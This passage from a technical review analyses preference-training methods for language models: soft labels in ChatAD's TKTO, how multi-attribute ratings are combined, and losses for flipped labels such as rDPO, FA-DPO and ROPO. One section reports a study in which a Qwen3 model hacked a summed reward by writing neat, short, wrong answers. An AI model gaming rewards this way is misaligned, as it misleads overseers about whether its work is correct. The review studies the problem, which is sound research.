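| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.97 | 36.77 | 80.80% |
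| KTO | 69.00 | 52.52 | 81.30% |
| TKTO | 69.83 | 29.04 | 81.90% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for almost all of the improvement in reasoning and classification. TKTO beats KTO by 0.83 points on reasoning and 0.6 on classification. On a random sample of 1,000 test questions, 0.6 points is six questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reasoning score is also less reliable because GPT-5 graded the test answers and GPT-5.1 supplied half of the training score, so a model could gain by learning to produce answers that this family of judges rates highly.

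Forecasting is the only task where TKTO and KTO differ by much. TKTO's error is 29.04 and KTO's is 52.52, a relative reduction of 45%. ChatAD reports a gain of 23.48%, but that figure is the difference in units of error. KTO made forecasting worse than no further training, and its error was almost 16 units higher than that of supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning is the better comparison for TKTO. TKTO's error is 7.73 units lower than that of supervised fine-tuning.

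The way ChatAD measures forecasting error makes even the large difference hard to interpret. A program extracts the numbers from each answer, with help from a language model, and cuts the forecast and the true series to the same length. The average excludes answers without readable numbers and any forecast with an error above 1,000, so an error of 999 raises the average but an error of 1,001 does not count. TKTO's model produced readable forecasts 74.6% of the time and the starting model 41.5%, so their averages cover different sets of questions. ChatAD does not give this rate for KTO. If it was close to TKTO's, about 18 extra forecasts with errors near 1,000, out of about 750, would be enough to produce the entire difference.

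It's also unclear which loss the KTO row used. If it used standard KTO, the comparison changes both the loss and the labels. If it used ChatAD's logarithmic losses with binary labels, the comparison isolates the effect of the soft labels but doesn't include standard KTO.

TKTO made little difference on anomaly detection, the task the models were built for. On single questions, accuracy stayed at 92.23% while the false positive rate rose from 4.55% to 5.18%. In multi-turn conversations, accuracy rose from 95.69% to 96.07% and the false positive rate from 1.95% to 2.19%. ChatAD reports no KTO result for this task, so the small rise in false positives could come from the soft labels or just from further training on data mostly from other tasks.

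ChatAD claims that hard labels make training unstable when scores lie near the threshold, between 58 and 62, and that soft labels improve stability. The formula supports part of this claim, because a small change in a score causes only a small change in the label, and the log-ratios have finite targets. Experiments would be needed to show that results vary less between runs, and the paper has no repeated runs, no TKTO training curves and no tests of other thresholds or steepness values. It also doesn't report how many answers score near 60, which determines how much trouble a hard threshold would cause.

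### Different faults with the same score

A composite score also does not show which quality an answer lacks. The table shows three invented answers rated on ChatAD's scales. The text below it explains the last column.

| Answer | Format (25) | Correctness (50) | Fluency (25) | Person (100) | S | c | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 25 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
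| Correct but malformed | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Middling throughout | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

All three answers get c = 0.5, so TKTO pulls each one back to its probability under the reference model. But these answers are very different for a forecasting service, because a program could repair the malformed answer, while no later step would detect the wrong one.

Less information is lost over a whole dataset. S is a weighted sum, so ten more points for correctness always add 5 to S, and a model that sees enough varied answers can learn how much each quality contributes. But a weighted sum also lets high ratings for some qualities make up for low ratings for others. Perfect format and fluency add 25 points to S, as much as perfect correctness. If format and fluency are much easier to learn, the model can improve its average score without becoming more accurate.

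In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on the equally weighted sum of rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterward.

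Giving correctness twice the weight of each of the other rewards raised the final accuracy to 45.9%, still ten points below the starting model. ChatAD's judge uses the same two-to-one ratio for correctness against format and fluency, but its setup is safer in two ways. The person's mark makes up half the score, and the training answers are fixed in advance, so the model cannot be rewarded for shortcuts it finds during training. Repeated rounds of generating and scoring answers would remove the second protection.

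The collapse also depends on the training algorithm and the model. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, equal weights left the Qwen model's accuracy at 52.5% and 54.3%, and they nearly doubled a weaker model's accuracy, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

### Plain averages

Users of most multi-attribute datasets have to combine the ratings themselves. UltraFeedback contains ratings for the same four qualities, including truthfulness, that Melikidze and colleagues average in their system. On a five-point scale, an answer rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three qualities has the same mean as an answer rated 4 for all four.

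HelpSteer2 avoids part of the problem by asking raters to score overall helpfulness as well as correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Averaging all five scores would make little sense, because a more verbose answer is not necessarily better. Using only the helpfulness score lets the rater decide how much each quality matters in each answer, so a serious error can be decisive in one and minor in another. However, the score does not show how the rater weighed the qualities.

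The choice of weights hardly matters when the ratings rise and fall together. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 prompts, using a reward model to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and these scores were highly correlated. The Qwen model's final average was 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with weights that adapted during training. The same reward model produced both the training signal and the test scores.

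### Labels that widen when ratings conflict

A label can record a conflict between ratings instead of hiding it. *Bringing Multimodal Large Language Models to Infrared-Visible Image Fusion Quality Assessment* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for pictures that combine an ordinary photograph with a thermal image. People had scored each picture from 1 to 5 for its thermal information, texture, artifacts and sharpness. The overall score was the plain mean of these four scores on every test image.

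Guo and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution over the five levels. The target is a bell curve centred on the overall score, with a width of

0.3 + 0.45δ

where δ is the standard deviation of the four ratings, and the width cannot exceed 1.2. Take two pictures with an overall score of 3. If all four ratings are 3, the target puts about 99% of its weight on level 3. If two ratings are 5 and two are 1, level 3 gets 34%, levels 2 and 4 get 24% each, and levels 1 and 5 get 9% each.

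The confidence score c cannot do this because it describes a choice between only two outcomes, so an average of 0.5 already fixes the width. But the method also compares pictures in pairs, and it uses their widths to calculate a soft preference label. If two pictures score 4 and 3, the probability that the first is better is 0.99 when raters agree on each picture, and 0.72 when both pictures have the greatest width. The same calculation could produce p for pairs of language-model answers.

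This only makes sense if conflicting ratings signal real doubt about which picture is better. Guo and colleagues checked this on 1,100 pictures that five experts had each rated. Conflict between the average ratings for the four qualities correlated at 0.42 with the experts' disagreement about overall quality. So conflict provides some of the information that extra raters would, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the experts' disagreement.

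Making the width of the labels depend on conflict in the ratings barely improved the ranking of pictures. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.633 with a fixed width and 0.634 with the conflict-dependent width. It reached 0.648 only when an added loss term compared pictures of different scenes. However, the labels did make the model's uncertainty better reflect conflict in the ratings, raising the correlation between that conflict and the spread of the model's predictions from −0.24 to 0.31.

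Scoring methods ranked pictures with conflicting ratings poorly. In the third of the test set with the most conflict, none of the eleven methods had a correlation above about 0.25. Guo and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which bunches such pictures in the middle of the scale, but the bunching looks too slight to be the whole explanation. The standard deviation of the human scores was 0.222 for these pictures and 0.265 for those with the least conflict. The usual correction for a narrower range would lower the correlation for their own model from 0.57 to about 0.51, but it actually fell to 0.21. When a picture is excellent in some ways and poor in others, its exact rank probably depends on weights that the experts do not share.

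### A gate that keeps only agreement

The strictest treatment removes answers with conflicting ratings from the training data. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness, and a fourth copy deducted up to 0.15 points for flaws. An answer counts as good if all three scores are at least 7 and as bad if all three are at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the scores must also be below 2.5. The method discards all other answers.

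Of 54,236 answers, it kept 1,871 (3.45%), split almost evenly between good and bad. All three answers in the table above would fail a gate like this, because a high rating on one quality, such as fluency, cannot offset a low rating on another, such as correctness. The remaining answers have extreme scores, averaging 9.2 for the good ones and 2.4 for the bad ones. With the doubtful answers removed, graded labels would add little information. Yao and colleagues then train with real KTO on binary labels.

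| Training data for KTO | Examples | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 |
| Existing preference data, split into single answers | 20,000 | 7.25 |
| All generated answers | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| Random selection | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Gate without the variance rule | 4,297 | 7.24 |
| Gate without the deductions | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Full gate | 1,871 | 7.50 |

GPT-4o gave each answer to MT-Bench's 80 questions a score out of 10, and the results are averages over four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11. Training on the gated data clearly beat training on random data from the same pool, but the gain over the starting model was much smaller, at 0.09 points. Accuracy on instructions that a program can check rose from 52.7% to 57.3%, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

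The gains were uneven. The mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness judge penalises long derivations. A gate that requires an answer to pass on every quality makes this worse, because a correct but long proof can never count as good. With Llama 3.1 8B in place of Mistral, the gate kept almost the same share of answers, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

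It is also unclear which part of the gate contributes most to the result. Three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance above 2.5 only if two are at or near one end of that range and the third is near the other, and the same is true between 1 and 4. The variance rule should therefore remove few answers, yet without it the gate kept more than twice as many. The deductions change a score by at most 0.15, but leaving them out lowered the result by 0.26. Replacing the Qwen judges with Llama 3.1 70B changed more than a quarter of the selected answers but lowered the result by only 0.05.

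The experiments do not separate the effect of agreement among judges from the effect of extreme scores. The single-judge version used the 1,871 answers with the highest helpfulness scores, which would leave it with few or no bad examples. A fairer test would select equal numbers of answers with very high and very low average scores, regardless of whether the judges agreed.

The gate cut KTO training from 3.8 to 0.6 GPU-hours, but generating and scoring the answers took another 13.2. The judges are all copies of one model, so their ratings of an answer can agree because of a shared flaw.

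### Choosing the weights

ChatAD gives the AI judge and the person equal weight and does not test other values. Its nominal weights may also differ from the real ones, because a rating's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If nearly every answer gets full marks for format, format adds the same amount to nearly every S and rarely affects which answer scores higher.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes a drawback of each common way to combine quality ratings. Weighted sums need a lot of tuning, ranks discard the size of the differences, and rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to outliers.

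Changing the weights may not have the intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several weightings of quality dimensions for diagrams of business processes. Whichever dimension the weights favoured, the Qwen model's diagrams improved in pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy a diagram is to understand) and got worse in syntax. The paper suggests that simplifying the diagrams was the easiest way to improve, and that this had more influence than the weights. A three-to-one emphasis on one dimension seemed to make the reward less informative.

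Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training. A reward gets more weight when its average lags behind the others, when it fluctuates or when it has stopped improving. In the mathematics experiment, this raised accuracy from 37.5% with equal weights to 60.7%, but it lowered format compliance from 94% to 70% and the plain average of the three measures from 75.4 to 66.8. The adaptive method therefore did worse on the original sum, and it looks better only because accuracy matters more than format in mathematics, which equal weights do not reflect.

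*MatrixReward* (2026) keeps the weights but replaces the weighted sum with a score based on an answer's distance from the best and worst rating profiles. A common formula of this kind divides the distance from the worst profile by the sum of both distances. The last column of the table of invented answers applies this formula to the judge's marks, with full marks and zero as the two extremes. The correct but malformed answer comes first and the fluent but wrong one last, although their totals are equal. In the paper's experiments, distance-based scoring averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for a weighted average. With full marks and zero as the extremes, as in the table, the result was 60.8, so most of the gain came from using the best and worst profiles that occurred in the data.

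The weights can be learned from people's overall preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one reward model to predict both the separate ratings and which answer people chose, so that what the model learns from each task can help with the other. Its theory assumes that the combined ratings and the overall preference rise together. This is reasonable for most answers but least certain for those that are good in one respect and bad in another, where the choice of weights matters most.

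## The mathematics of training when some labels are wrong

Flipped labels need a separate analysis because the preference behind them may be perfectly clear. In the random-flip model, each label is flipped independently with the same probability e, which is below one half and assumed for now to be known.

Two responses to this model are label smoothing at rate e and robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024. Both use the same flip probability, but they change the DPO loss in opposite directions.

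### A loss that is right on average

The DPO loss is L(h) = −log σ(h), where h is now the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. The loss for the reverse order is L(−h). The aim is to find a combination aL(h) + bL(−h) whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label.

Suppose the true winner has margin h. With probability 1 − e the record is correct, and the combination is aL(h) + bL(−h). With probability e the record is reversed, so the combination becomes aL(−h) + bL(h). The average is

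[a(1 − e) + be] L(h) + [ae + b(1 − e)] L(−h)

This equals L(h) if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, which requires a = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and b = −e/(1 − 2e). The rDPO loss is therefore

**[(1 − e)L(h) − eL(−h)] / (1 − 2e)**

At e = 0.1 this is 1.125L(h) − 0.125L(−h). Smoothing at the same rate adds the second term instead of subtracting it, giving 0.9L(h) + 0.1L(−h).

The construction comes from classification. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) generalised a two-class result to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the noise matrix, which lists how often each true class is recorded as each class. This is usually called backward correction because the inverse works backward through the noise process.

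The name rDPO is used for more than one loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives that name to the smoothing formula, with its plus sign, and bases a theoretical comparison with its own method on that formula. Readers can tell which loss an "rDPO" result is about by checking the sign, preferably in the code.

### Opposite pushes at the same flip rate

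With r = σ(h) as before, differentiating the rDPO loss gives the gradient weight

w = [(1 − e)(1 − r) + er] / (1 − 2e) = (1 − r) + e/(1 − 2e)

With smoothing, the linear-mixing weight p − r becomes (1 − e) − r. At e = 0.1 and r = 0.9 this weight is 0, so training on the pair stops. At the same values, the DPO weight is 0.1 and the rDPO weight is 0.225. With e still at 0.1, the rDPO weight stays above 0.125 however large the margin h grows. At h = 8 it is about 370 times the DPO weight.

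When e = 0.1, rDPO is in effect linear mixing with a target of 1.125, which is not a valid probability because it exceeds 1. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows for classification that correcting symmetric noise amounts to label smoothing with a negative rate. In the notation used here, that rate is −e/(1 − 2e), or −0.125.

The opposite signs are easier to understand over many labels. Suppose everyone prefers the short necklace answer, but 10% of the labels are wrong. Plain DPO then settles at r = 0.9, because the errors make a unanimous preference look weaker. rDPO moves the average target back to 1. Smoothing moves it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same value that a second round of random flips would give. So smoothing does not undo the flips, but it does limit how far any one label, right or wrong, can move the model.

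A third loss follows from the same noise model. The probability that the dataset records this winner is (1 − e)r + e(1 − r), and the exact likelihood loss is minus its logarithm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) relates the other two losses to this one: the smoothing loss is an upper bound on it, and rDPO is an unbiased correction. In classification, this approach is called forward correction because it adds noise to the predictions instead of removing it from the labels.

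| Gradient weight at e = 0.1 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

At r = 0.02, the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label, so the label may well be wrong. Only the exact likelihood then sharply reduces the weight, much as KTO does.

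Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood, like smoothing, is a biased estimate of the clean loss. They are right about its value, but with enough labels the exact-likelihood loss is still lowest when r equals the true preference probability, because (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) then matches the recorded vote share.

### Bias, variance and boundedness

The next table uses the earlier pair, for which everyone prefers the same answer but 10% of the labels are wrong. The targets are for that answer.

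| Loss | Target if the label is right | Target if it is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| rDPO | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.00 | 0.375 |

rDPO removes the bias and pays for it in variance. For a single label, its mean squared error is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for DPO and 0.09 for smoothing. Averaged over independent labels, rDPO overtakes smoothing at three labels and DPO at six. It needs far more labels when people are divided. If 70% truly prefer the short answer, the flips only lower the expected vote share from 0.70 to 0.66, and rDPO needs 79 labels to beat plain DPO. The correction therefore pays off mainly for clear preferences on which many labels bear.

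Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses classifiers that can memorise their training data. If an example appears many times, loss correction very probably beats memorising the noisy labels. If it appears only a few times, correction has a substantial chance of making the predictions worse, and label smoothing can be the better choice. Liu adds that rare examples may also have more wrong labels, because they are harder to judge.

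Because each pair has only one label, rDPO depends on errors cancelling across pairs that share features. When a pair's label is flipped, rDPO pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than DPO does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh it.

The minus sign also allows the rDPO loss to go below zero, which the DPO loss cannot do. At e = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the rDPO loss for a recorded label is already −0.17, and it keeps falling by about 0.125 for each further unit of margin. A model that can memorise every pair can therefore lower this loss without limit by favouring every recorded winner more and more strongly, including the wrong ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* already pointed out that the corrected loss can be negative. The exact likelihood loss, by contrast, stays between 0.11 and 2.30 at this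 flip rate.

There are partial remedies. *Label Noise* (2023) argues that noisy labels imply a minimum achievable average loss, and that training should not push the loss below it. It also reports that forward corrections usually perform slightly better than backward ones, although the theory behind them is somewhat weaker. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests mixing the noise matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming a lower flip rate. Assuming a rate of 5% instead of 10% reduces the constant push from 0.125 to 0.056.

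Overestimating the flip rate is risky. If the true rate is 5% and the designer assumes 10%, the average target on a unanimous pair is 1.06, which is above 1, so even the average loss has no lower limit.

### The error bound and the first experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main bound for log-linear models, which in practice means a language model with only its last layer left to train. The error in the learned parameters is of the order of

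√(d/n) / (sβ(1 − 2e))

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs, and s the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible margins. If the starting model's answers cover the relevant features well, the shortfall in reward has the same dependence on d, n and e.

A flip rate of e therefore multiplies the error bound by 1/(1 − 2e), and compensating for it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The result assumes that the flip rate is known and that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a full neural network, the bound contains an extra term that does not shrink to zero as the data grow. The result is only an upper bound for rDPO, so it does not prove that other losses do worse.

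The paper's first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps with the flipped labels, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for smoothing. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. These conditions were close to ideal for rDPO, since the flips were random, the rate was known, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the corrected loss again had the highest reward, at 0.94, but smoothing did better than the uncorrected loss, at 0.87 compared with 0.78.

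The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with no planted flips. The figures give the improvement in win rate over the starting model.

| Model | DPO | Smoothing, e = 0.1 | rDPO, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The comparison favors rDPO because the researchers tried four assumed flip rates for it, found 0.1 best, and used the same rate for smoothing. But the ranking was the same in a later test by Luo and colleagues, who flipped labels at random and gave both methods the true flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped, win rates against DPO trained on clean labels were 46.6% for rDPO, 41.7% for DPO trained on the flipped labels, and 36.6% for smoothing.

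### How much noise uncorrected training tolerates

Flipping labels at random with probability below one half weakens a preference but does not reverse it, so a model may still learn which answer is better without any correction for the flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove bounds on how often such a model ranks new pairs wrongly. The bounds cover DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) and apply after a limited number of training steps rather than at the optimum, which is closer to how people fine-tune language models.

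In their setting each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters, and the right answer, a single token, depends on the cluster. A concentration parameter γ says how tight the clusters are. If their centres are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

e ≤ ½ − O(((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N))

for N training examples, then with high probability the share of wrongly ranked pairs is at most

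c exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant.

The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the second formula, so more noise does not weaken the guarantee as long as the flip rate stays below the threshold. The threshold moves towards one half with more data and away from it with looser clusters. The sample size needed to tolerate a given flip rate e grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on e as in the rDPO bound. When the flip rate is close to one half, the error rate rises roughly linearly to 50%.

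In a controlled test, Im and Li drew 512-dimensional artificial data from the distribution the theorem assumes and trained linear models with all three losses. They varied γ from 1/8 to 2, the sample size from 200 to 2,000 and the flip rate from 0 to 0.5, averaging 100 runs for each setting. With tight clusters or more data, accuracy fell slowly as the flip rate rose and dropped steeply only near 0.5. With loose clusters, it declined at much lower flip rates. These results agree with the theory, although the bound is weak for the loosest clusters (γ = 1/8), where the exponential factor is 0.47, compared with about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1.

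Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets. Training tolerated more flipped labels on questions about willingness to make acausal trades than on questions about a desire to remove safety precautions. The average embeddings of the two classes were 18.3 apart in the first dataset and 5.1 apart in the second. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the classes further in both datasets and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust. Im and Li recommend measuring this separation before training and choosing a noise-aware loss if it is poor, but they did not test any such loss, and two datasets provide limited evidence.

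Their error measure counts only the ranking of a pair, but rDPO corrects the size of the margin. Luo and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation that fitted a linear preference model to randomly flipped labels. The average angle between the fitted and true preference directions was 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO, but the total error, which also counts the scale, was 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for rDPO.

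### When the flip rate depends on the pair

A single flip rate means that labels are as likely to be wrong on obvious choices as on close ones. Im and Li's second noise model instead sets the probability of a correct label to σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true reward difference and ω is the level of uncertainty. At ω = 1, the label is wrong 38% of the time for a difference of 0.5 but only 5% of the time for a difference of 3. Their bounds also hold for this model, with small adjustments. When each example has its own flip rate, they expect the theorem to apply with the average rate.

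rDPO can set the wrong targets if it uses the average flip rate when flip rates differ between pairs. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a true preference of 0.95 and no flips, and the other half are close, with a true preference of 0.60 and a flip rate of 20%. The average flip rate is 10%. Using this rate, rDPO sets an average target of 1.06 for the clear pairs, which is too high and, because it exceeds 1, leaves the loss with no finite optimum. The average target for the close pairs is 0.575, which is below the true preference of 0.60.

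Flipped labels do more harm when they depend on a feature of the answers, because they can change what the model learns to prefer. For example, if raters misread long answers more often, the errors no longer cancel across pairs. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, making the flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference raised the average angle error from 0.383 to about 0.59 for both DPO and rDPO.

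Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, address this with flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). It uses the exact likelihood loss but gives each pair its own flip rate,

e = σ(⟨ω, features⟩ + ω₀)

which is a logistic regression trained alongside the language model. (Here ω is a list of coefficients.) The features are the length of the answers, their log-probability under the model and their implicit reward, each as an average over the two answers and as an absolute difference. Swapping the answers leaves all of them unchanged.

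The gradient weight is the DPO weight multiplied by (1 − 2e)r / ((1 − 2e)r + e). At e = 0 this is ordinary DPO. At e = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the weight becomes negative, so training treats the label as reversed. Neither smoothing nor rDPO can adjust the weight of an individual pair in this way.

Estimating e is the hard part, because labels alone do not determine it. If 66% of the labels on similar pairs favour the first answer, the true preference could be 0.66 with no flips, 0.70 with a flip rate of 10%, or 0.90 with a flip rate of 30%. FA-DPO chooses between such explanations through its assumptions:

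- The flip rate really is a logistic function of the chosen features, and these vary enough to identify the coefficients.
- No pair has a flip rate of exactly 0.5, where the label carries no information.
- The preference model is already accurate when training estimates the flip rates.
- True preferences stay at least a fixed distance away from 50–50.

The last condition comes from a proof in the extended version, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). If people are evenly split, flipping the labels leaves the split unchanged, so the labels contain no information about e. In general, the information they contain about e is proportional to (1 − 2p)², apart from a factor that varies less. The (1 − 2p)² term is about 20 times smaller at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.95. FA-DPO can therefore learn least about flips on close pairs, where errors are probably most common.

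The third condition is circular. One theorem shows that the preference model converges to the right answer if the estimated flip rates are right, and another shows that the estimated flip rates converge to the right values if the preference model is right. Neither covers the usual situation, in which both start out wrong. Xu and colleagues rely on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. They fit the flip model during a warm-up period, then alternate between updating the preference model and the flip model. Leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy in their tests, in one setting from 98% to 77%.

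With only one label per pair, no method can reliably tell whether a close pair's label was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew a pair's true margin d, and initially considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). This minimum is 30% when the true preference probability is 0.7 and 10% when it is 0.9. Features such as length can help only by changing the estimated probability of a flip before anyone looks at the label.

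Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with planted flips that mostly met its assumptions. They first removed many near-ties by dropping UltraFeedback pairs whose scores were within half a point of each other. They then chose which labels to flip using a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, but its estimated flip rates still had a correlation of 0.935 with the planted ones, so length must have driven most of the flips. With 40% of labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO, which is worse than guessing. This is good evidence that a flip model helps when errors depend on a feature included in the model. It is much weaker evidence that one helps with misclicks and close calls, where no such feature may exist.

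## Experiments that add known errors and ties

Real preference datasets don't record which labels are wrong, so researchers add known errors themselves. They swap the winner and the loser in a known share of pairs, train several methods on the same corrupted data from the same starting model, and compare the resulting models' answers. To create ties, they add pairs of equally good answers and pick the recorded winner at random.

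Win rates in these experiments depend on the opponent. A win rate against DPO trained on clean labels shows how much damage the noise did. If the opponent is instead DPO trained on the same corrupted labels, the win rate shows how much the method helped, but it can rise just because the noise made the opponent worse.

### Ignoring suspect pairs

DPO pushes hardest on pairs where the model disagrees most with the label, and flipped labels tend to be among them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduced this push by adding a second term to the DPO loss, 1 − r, which is the probability the model gives to the recorded loser. The gradient weight becomes

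w = 4α(1 − r)(1 + αr) / (1 + α)²

With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight falls from 1.00 at r = 0.5 to 0.31 at r = 0.02, while DPO's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

The added term also has an optimum that random flips do not move if their rate is below one half. If a share p of the labels favours the first answer, the term averages p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. This is a straight line in r, so it is lowest at r = 1 whenever p is above one half, and such flips keep p above one half. However, a pair on which people split 55 to 45 has the same optimum as a unanimous one, so the term keeps the direction of a preference but not its strength, which soft labels preserve. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because it gives softer probabilities, which could protect minority views.

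Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It generates new answers to the prompts from those pairs and adds pairs in which an original answer is preferred to a new one.

The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on three datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows Mistral's win rates against fixed reference answers.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Reddit summaries, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
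|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO lost about 3 points on each dataset, while DPO lost 8 on one and 13 on the other. But ROPO was already 16 points ahead on summaries before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues take this lead as a sign that the original labels are noisy, but it could also come from the new answers, which the other methods did not get. In their ablation on UltraFeedback, most of the benefit came from the new loss. At 40% flips, the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering added 1.7 points, and the new pairs lowered it by 0.4. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call filtering the most effective part.

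The rDPO results fit the theory well: a correction that always adds variance should help only when there is a lot of bias to remove. Across both models and all three datasets, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six comparisons without planted flips, in three of six with 20% flips, and in none with 40%. Smoothing did worse than DPO in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all nine with Mistral.

### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

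Dropping a flipped pair wastes it, because the reversed label would be correct. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to recover such pairs. It treats each pair as a mixture of three states and works out the mixture from the model's own margin h:

1. It keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins, and computes z, the number of standard deviations by which a pair's margin exceeds the mean.
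2. It gives the clean state a score of z/0.55, the flipped state −z/0.55 and the tied state −|z|/1.15, and adds a fixed starting weight to each. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that sum to 1.
3. It weights three losses accordingly. The clean state uses the DPO loss and the flipped state uses the DPO loss for the reverse order. The tied state uses log(1 + exp(|h|)), which pushes the margin back towards zero.
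4. It blends the result with plain DPO. The first 7% of training is plain DPO only. After that, the corrected loss can take up to 85% of the total, depending on how clearly one state dominates.

The three weights act as constants in each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing how it sorts the pair.

Suppose the mean margin and the standard deviation are both 1 and the necklace pair has a margin of 0, so z is −1. With equal starting weights, the pair counts as 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% clean, and the corrected loss makes up 76% of the total. PLC-DPO then gives the pair a gradient weight of −0.22, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO, so training pushes the model towards the reverse of the recorded order.

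This is odd, because a margin of 0 means the model has learned nothing about the pair either way. When margins are measured from the mean, a pair that lags behind the others looks flipped, and pairs with average margins are the most likely to count as tied. A starting weight that favours the clean state would reduce this effect. Cho and colleagues treat the starting weights as fixed constants and don't include them in their published settings.

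### Results with 0 to 30% flips

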